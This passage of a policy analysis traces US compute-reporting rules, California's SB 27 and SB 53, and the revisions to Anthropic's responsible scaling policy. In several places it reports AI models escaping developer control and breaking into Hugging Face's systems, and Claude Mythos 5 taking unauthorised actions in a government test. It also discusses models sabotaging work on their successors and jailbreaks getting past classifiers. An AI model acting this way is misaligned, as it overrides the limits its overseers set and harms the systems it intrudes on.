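On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) that September states that the bureau had collected information through the survey, and it exempts companies that had "already submitted complete information" from reporting the same activity again. The notice does not name the companies or say how many replied. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

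In its September notice, the bureau mainly proposed a regular reporting schedule. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model or had acquired a large cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects in the executive order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its first report, the company would have to keep reporting each quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing new to report. The bureau left biological models for a separate survey.

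The bureau also revised the definition of a cluster, dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre and raising the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. Developers were starting to spread training over several sites, so the first change probably closed a gap in the reporting rule. In this small case, an office had both the power to revise a technical rule and some understanding of why it should, which the other American thresholds have lacked.

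The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. The range is odd for an agency that had already surveyed the industry, though the bureau may have been protecting confidential answers. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a mixture of reasons for the rule. In its public statement, it emphasised safety, resistance to cyberattack and the risk of misuse by hostile states or groups. The legal notice had to fit the Defense Production Act, so much of it is about whether the armed forces could rely on AI in aircraft, missile launchers and signals intelligence. The bureau also said the data would be used to decide whether the government should stimulate the development of more dual-use models. The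 legal basis that made reporting possible so quickly therefore also gave the government a reason to speed up the projects that the originators had wanted it to watch.

Republicans in Congress and free-market groups argued that the Act, a law about wartime production, did not authorise the government to supervise private software research. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", and that July the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation.

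### Revocation

Public comments on the quarterly rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. In mid-November, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Commerce never finished the rule, and no company filed a quarterly report.

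The survey had existed for 360 days. Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, the two models that Epoch AI had estimated to be above 10²⁶ by mid-2025, both came out after the revocation, Grok-3 within a month. So the reporting ended at about the time models began to exceed the model threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether the survey changed any company's conduct, because the answers are secret.

### Where the threshold and the reporting reappeared

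Five days before the revocation, the same bureau published an export-control rule, usually called the AI diffusion framework. Most of it rationed advanced chips among foreign countries. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models whose weights were already public. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the bureau announced it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it.

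The Biden administration added an export control alongside the existing reporting duty, so the duty was not really converted to a new purpose. The two rules shared little besides a compute threshold and an agency. Their purposes did overlap, since section 4.2 already required companies to report how they protected their weights from theft. The new administration then dropped both rules.

California borrowed even less from the order. SB 53 copies its threshold, including the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) quotes. Developers must send the state reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use, but they don't have to report planned training runs or list their clusters.

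Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, is a better candidate for conversion. It creates a category of "covered frontier models" that developers may disclose to the government before release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Executive Order 14110, but describes the oversight as voluntary, with no licensing or required clearance. An earlier draft reportedly provided for access up to 90 days before release. The White House pulled that draft after the president reportedly worried about competition with Chinese models, and the signed version allows 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

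The new order revived the idea that officials should see a powerful model before the public does, but it did not bring back compute reporting. Under the quarterly rule, Commerce could have learned of a model up to six months before training began, early enough to ask about security or plan tests. A government that first sees a model 30 days before release is too late to prevent any earlier theft of the weights or trouble the model caused inside the company.

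### Why the reporting was lost

The obvious explanation is the legal form, since President Trump could revoke an executive order without asking Congress.

But the revocation removed less than it seems to have. The proposed rule cited three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, Executive Order 14110, and Executive Order 13603, through which an earlier president had delegated powers under the Act to Commerce. Only one of these disappeared on 20 January. Commerce had lost its instruction to survey AI companies, but it could still have surveyed them as part of its ordinary studies of American industry. Nor does legal form sort the survivors from the casualties very well:

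| Measure | Legal form | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting under section 4.2 | Executive order | President Trump revoked it on his first day |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed regulation | Commerce never finished it |
| Export control on model weights | Published regulation | Commerce dropped it in May 2025 |
| Treasury rule on investment in China | Final regulation, based on a Biden executive order | Survived the change of president |
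| US AI Safety Institute | Decision within Commerce, no statute | Survived under a new name |

The other explanation is that nobody had a stake in the data. Hacker's account of lasting policies depends on organised groups that plan around them, and such groups are hard to find here. Companies had to do the reporting and got nothing in return. Researchers, insurers, journalists and state regulators could not see the reports, so they lost nothing when the reports stopped. At most 15 companies were reporting, too few for a compliance industry to have grown up. The testing institute, by contrast, had staff, laboratories and working agreements with AI companies that a new administration could use for its own purposes. The Treasury rule fitted both parties' aim of restraining Chinese AI.

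The reporting could end in a day because it rested on an executive order, but the lack of data users to defend it seems to better explain why nothing replaced it for so long. One case cannot settle this, because the winning party had promised to repeal the order by name, and the president might have done so even if data users had objected. Secrecy left the reports without defenders, but there was a good reason for it, the risk of spying that Sastry and colleagues had raised.

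The case is also weak evidence about whether access matters. The same election ended both the reporting and much of the originators' influence in Washington, so it is hard to say whether the reporting would have lasted if they had stayed. Congress may still provide a firmer legal basis for requiring information from developers. In September 2026, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would restore the government's power to question developers, though not necessarily about compute.

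### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would use compute reporting for a more ambitious purpose, to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power a leading developer could devote to this work and make the developer wait before using a new model internally to train others. The governor's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but did not name them.

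The bill described in Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* would require developers to publish a monthly account of the compute they use for risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the account. The state could also require a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation, but it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing limits.

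In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses it as a way to slow progress in AI capabilities, though he says that a year earlier he would have feared clumsy or overly aggressive implementation. He also reports that one OpenAI employee liked other provisions but worried about caps set as a fraction of compute.

That worry is well founded. Suppose the cap were 25 per cent. A company with 100 units of compute could use 25 for self-improvement. If it doubled its total to serve more customers, it could use 50, doubling the research the law was meant to restrain without changing the share. Quarterly reviews could correct for this, but only if the office tracked absolute amounts as well as shares.

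A company could also easily falsify a share by overstating its total compute or hiding some of the compute it used for self-improvement. If it used 40 units out of 100 on self-improvement, it could appear to meet the cap by claiming a total of 160. Or it could report 25 units out of 100 and run another 50 in an unreported cluster, which would make the true share half. The lost cluster reports would have helped officials detect both methods by listing large clusters with their locations and capacities, partly from owners other than the developer. Evaluators in California would have to build that list themselves from electricity bills, chip purchases and cloud contracts, some of them in other states or abroad.

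The old reports would not have been enough, though. Section 4.2 covered single training runs above 10²⁶ operations, while AI research includes thousands of smaller experiments and a growing amount of work by AI agents that write code and analyse results. The same chips can run a model for a customer in the morning and for the company's own researchers in the afternoon. To tell these uses apart, an evaluator needs the company's job logs and must judge what each job was for, since a coding agent that improves a product may also be improving the tools that build the next model.

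SB 27 could probably work without the federal reporting if evaluators had deep access to the companies, but it would be weak against a company determined to hide a cluster. It is undecided who would pay for the evaluators' access, and Focal News reports that the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out.

In other respects the bill avoids the weaknesses of the federal scheme. It would be a statute, it names an office to revise the limits, and its reports would be public, so researchers, journalists and rival companies could rely on them. Two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring it with Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. Bonta is also suing OpenAI over its conduct before release. He alleges that the company failed to secure its testing in the summer of 2026 and that experimental models escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging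 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Section 4.2 had required developers to report on security and red-teaming before release, though a report to Commerce might not have prevented the break-in.

The legislature's session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, and lawmakers may change the bill a great deal. The bill also faces opposition from Washington through a December 2025 executive order meant to counter state AI laws.

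## Responsible scaling policies inside AI companies

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023. Only Anthropic can change it, so no election can revoke it. People who defended the idea from the start have worked on the text inside the company. If safety ideas keep working because their supporters keep access, this one should have kept working.

### From capability threshold to pause

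METR's 2023 outline of a responsible scaling policy left the details to each company. Anthropic's version begins with a capability that the company considers too dangerous to release without stronger protection. Its best-developed threshold concerns chemical and biological weapons. Under the current wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

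Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test its models every three months and whenever their effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests had to include a margin, so that a model would fail them while it was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the threshold. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, if a model narrowly passed, Anthropic would test it again before it could become dangerous.

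A model that reached a capability threshold needed stronger safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable models. ASL-3 included a deployment standard to address misuse by customers and a security standard to address theft of the model's weights.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. The policy therefore did more than schedule tests, because it also required Anthropic to delay such a model until the safeguards were ready.

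Anthropic's commitment to pause had an exception from the beginning. Williams and Freund trace it through the early versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, went much further. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and would then press the US government to regulate. METR had allowed for something similar, but Anthropic put its exception in a footnote, and many readers took the pause to be unconditional.

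After the first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and tests in one domain were not designed to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal. Few companies would publish a three-day delay, but Anthropic dealt with the lapses partly by relaxing the rules. The October 2024 version extended the interval between tests to six months. It also dropped the fixed margin because nobody could predict capabilities precisely enough to calculate one.

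### The biological-weapons safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not determine from its tests whether its models had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had published a plan for four layers of deployment safeguards the previous October. Access controls let it adjust the restrictions for customers it has vetted, such as safety testers. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, screen each request and answer, scoring the answer while the main model is still writing it. A slower system looks for patterns afterwards, using a model that takes little compute to scan everything and a stronger one to examine whatever seems suspicious. The last layer is a procedure for responding to jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the safeguards. When someone finds one, Anthropic retrains the classifiers against it.

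For security, the plan required more than one person to approve access to the weights, allowed only approved software on staff computers, and included fake weights as bait for intruders.

Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That seems right about the threat, but changing the standard just before meeting it gives reason for suspicion.

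ASL-3 is still the best evidence that an RSP changed a company's conduct. In its post on version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers and that some other companies have since built similar ones. These safeguards address the danger in METR's original example of the would-be terrorist. But the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and the commitment to pause wasn't tested, because the company had the safeguards ready when it needed them and could afford them.

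### The spread to other companies

Anthropic's post says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised governments that they would each publish one. The Seoul commitments included the pause, under which a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its own thresholds.

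By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also lists six companies that made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework, including France's Mistral and three Chinese developers.

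In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It would explain why frameworks spread quickly among companies that compete for the same researchers, and perhaps why the more demanding parts spread less well.

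### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues from the research group SaferAI compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention, about 50 for a moderately detailed treatment and 100 for an exemplary one. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

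Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. The table's last column shows the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | All best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
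| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Almost none of the twelve companies had a process for finding risks it had not already listed. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On loss of control over a model, most described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. Governance was also weak, although companies could copy well-established methods from other industries. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role like a chief risk officer in detail.

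Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' documents and put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while a rival ranking that also counted other evidence gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The benchmark is deliberately demanding for such a young industry, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But it is hard to see how anyone could hold a company to a framework that leaves every important decision to the company.

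A company can remove an inconvenient threshold from its own framework. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, despite committing to share those results.

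### The dispute of 2023

Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors, had attacked the idea two years earlier in a post titled "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". The post was part of an argument that began among AI safety researchers within weeks of Anthropic's first policy, mostly on the forum LessWrong. In *Responsible Scaling Policies*, also on LessWrong, elifland collected the main posts. Many people on both sides thought AI development was moving too fast, but they disagreed about whether RSPs would help to slow it.

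Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy to offer and that RSPs gave them one. He called it "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that a company may train a larger model only if its tests show that this is appropriate. A pause would then start for a stated reason and end when the company had dealt with it.

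Holden Karnofsky also defended RSPs, but his ideal policy would go much further. In *We're Not Ready*, he described a worldwide pause that would also cover AI chip production and research into better algorithms. It would end only when developers could see how to make some further progress with negligible risk of catastrophe, and another pause might follow. He thought the whole process could plausibly take decades. He supported RSPs as a compromise that people with very different views could accept.

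The critics thought voluntary promises would make politicians believe the problem was under control and would draw attention away from a moratorium or a licensing law. They also doubted that the promises would ever constrain companies, since a company was unlikely to commit to safeguards it could not build. Finally, they complained that the most important parts were missing. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a published conversation from the same period, called Anthropic's policy an "IOU" on the most important questions.

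Later events have best supported the critics' complaint that the policy was an IOU. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more, and never clearly did. The critics were also right that the promises would not force a stop. By February 2026, Anthropic had never paused because it lacked a required safeguard.

The fear that RSPs would displace regulation looks weaker. California, New York and the EU have all built rules around company frameworks, so the voluntary policies gave legislators something to copy. Congress has passed no equivalent, but this is more likely because Washington turned against AI regulation than because RSPs exist. Hubinger was right that RSPs could become concrete policy that companies and legislators would adopt, but they did not become a way to pause.

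### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The new version instead listed what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. This table summarises the two lists as they stood in version 3.4.

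| If AI systems can ... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3-level protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against state-level thieves |
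| Commit sabotage from inside a position of trust, such as work on their successors | Report on the models' abilities, their behaviour and how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that they will not do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research on security, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and better red-teaming | All of the above to a higher standard, plus controls that bind even the chief executive |

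Anthropic also added two kinds of document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public goals with target dates, which the company says are "not hard commitments". In each Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it has decided to go ahead. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

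An appendix on competitors still provided for delay in two cases. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model past the automated-research threshold, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. This is probably the most likely situation, and a pause would also be hardest to keep then.

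### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic explained the change by reviewing what it had hoped the policy would do. It had wanted the RSP to force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launch, and to encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. It says both largely happened. It had also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected governments to be ready to help by the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone.

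The last two hopes failed, partly because the test results were unclear. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" between a model that is plainly safe and one that is plainly dangerous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the results do not establish that the risk is high either, because a model that knows facts about pathogens may not be able to help an amateur in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the result was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

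This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment, because people have to be able to tell when the "if" has been met. A company that is unsure can add safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, but it cannot easily use its own uncertainty to persuade a competitor to do the same or a legislature to require it.

Anthropic also argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The higher safeguards were also out of reach. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them, but thought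 this would go against the purpose of the policy.

The strength of this argument depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Amodei's Race to the Top relies on other companies copying Anthropic's good practices, while the case for version 3.0 assumes that they would not copy its pause. Both can be true, since a classifier costs a company far less than several months without a new model. But nobody has tested how rivals would respond, and Williams and Freund think a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger that could have prompted others to act. *Coordinated Pausing*, another GovAI publication, had already proposed an alternative. A developer whose model fails a set of danger tests pauses certain work, other developers are told and pause related work too, and they all resume only when they meet safety thresholds. The simplest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

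### The originators' part in the change

Karnofsky, a prominent defender of RSPs in 2023 who understood what the pause was for, led the work on version 3.0 and oversaw the pause's removal at the company that had first adopted an RSP. This central promise was removed even though its originators still had access to the text and nobody outside had misread it.

Access may have affected what replaced the pause. A manager with no interest in the original idea could have deleted the pause without replacing it. The Risk Reports keep part of METR's original exception, which required a company that kept scaling despite the danger to say so openly. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change, since it would have lost customers during a pause. Outsiders cannot tell how much conviction and competition each contributed to the decision, because both favoured it.

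Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy made this easy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it can make changes without warning. It has partly met METR's wish that changes should not be opaque, having published nine versions by July 2026 with a log of what changed. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments without any such explanation.

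The removal is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had joined. Those were also voluntary, and no government could enforce them.

### GovAI's assessment and the harsher critics

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep its promise to pause and follow through, but fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would give it a reason to understate the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they considered the best choice. They had never thought a pause likely, and they noted that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place.

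They also objected that without the pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting this would cause much less alarm than a broken promise. They objected too that Anthropic had reduced security against state-level thieves from a commitment to a recommendation, and that it sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to cut from its reports. They argued that if the underlying problem is competition, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

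Anthropic campaigned harder later in the year. In June, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm* reported that the company was arguing for a pause while insisting that no single company could manage the risk. By November, Amodei was proposing federal legislation that included risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast companies use AI to build better AI.

Others criticised the change more harshly. PC Gamer headlined its report on version 3.0 *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Some people told Williams and Freund's side of the debate that they had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the underlying strategy. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic speeds up the race to build superhuman AI in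 order to lead a race for higher standards, and that the standards it reaches are "still woefully inadequate". In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But xAI had removed its thresholds six months earlier. Stelling and colleagues had also already found that several companies measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which could let standards fall across the industry. Google DeepMind's framework contained many phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". It would therefore be hard to blame any later weakening at these companies on Anthropic's example alone.

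### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. None of the revisions restored the pause, though version 3.1 states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, of 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose every cut it makes in a public Risk Report. But it also lets the company show the uncut version to as few as 200 employees, whereas all staff with ordinary clearance could read it before. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

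The new documents have had some effect. In October, Anthropic finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological-weapons classifiers, almost three months ahead of its target, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The new documents also give outsiders more to dispute than they usually had under the old policy. METR, which had seen the uncut text of the August Risk Report, published a review that disagreed with part of the public version.

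The disagreement was about automated research, the threshold that Anthropic has found hardest to define. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Version 3.4 added that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

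*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public Risk Report then put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97, which in the example above would mean about 76-fold growth. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Zinner also reports that on 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

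Under the 2025 policy, a threshold like this called for safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic would have had to either stop until it had them or invoke its exception. Under version 3.4, it has to pursue the plans in the last row of the table and report on them. Readers cannot check the forecasts behind the decision because Anthropic withheld some of them, saying they could help competitors.

### Pauses outside the policy

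Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with their frameworks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. OpenAI also set up monitoring that alerts staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

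Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work in April, before its two incidents came to light in late July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to product work. This requirement resembles an if-then commitment, but it governed where staff worked, not whether the company could train or release a model.

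On 30 November Amodei announced a further delay, this time without an incident prompting it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and to improve alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones, a shorter version of the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security, and that its shares rose about 7 per cent that morning. One morning's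 trading is weak evidence, but investors did not seem to regard a short delay as ruinous.

The delay came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met. It dealt with stolen weights and misaligned models, the same two problems that the older policy would have required the company to solve first. Anthropic therefore still acted on these problems after dropping the requirement. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already objected to the summer's pauses as ad hoc and asked for slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. The November delay has the same weakness, because Anthropic itself will decide whether its progress by January is satisfactory and may extend the delay if it is not.

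## State laws built on company safety frameworks: California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic can rewrite its responsible scaling policy (RSP) whenever its board approves, and until 2026 no American law required an AI company to have such a policy or to follow it. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to do both. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in January 2027. In all three states the company still writes its own framework, so the effect of these laws depends largely on how freely they let the company rewrite it.

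### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), went further. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

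The bill also covered cloud companies. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, operators of computing clusters would have had to know their customers and be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model. Sastry and colleagues had proposed much the same thing a few months before.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
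| Shutdown | Developers and cluster operators must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's compute cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
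| Updating the compute threshold | A new state board | The legislature, on a department's advice |

SB 1047 reserved its largest fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. For a model that cost $1 billion in compute, the state could have sought up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, regardless of the model's cost or the harm caused. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but SB 53 omits the duty of care that the attorney general could have enforced under SB 1047.

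After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of researchers to advise him. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published that June, based its principles on "trust but verify" and gave priority to transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 was an attempt to put those priorities into law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, saw the same shift from liability to transparency in bills that other states were considering.

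The legislature also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a later California Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. These changes removed a good part of the verification from the bill's "trust but verify" approach. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

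### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

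Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by helping someone, at the level of an expert, to build or use a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon
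- by attacking computer systems without meaningful human supervision, or by doing something else unsupervised that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- by evading the control of its developer or user

Harm from information that is already public elsewhere does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price. Shevlane and colleagues put "extreme" harm at tens of thousands of deaths, so California's threshold is hundreds of times lower.

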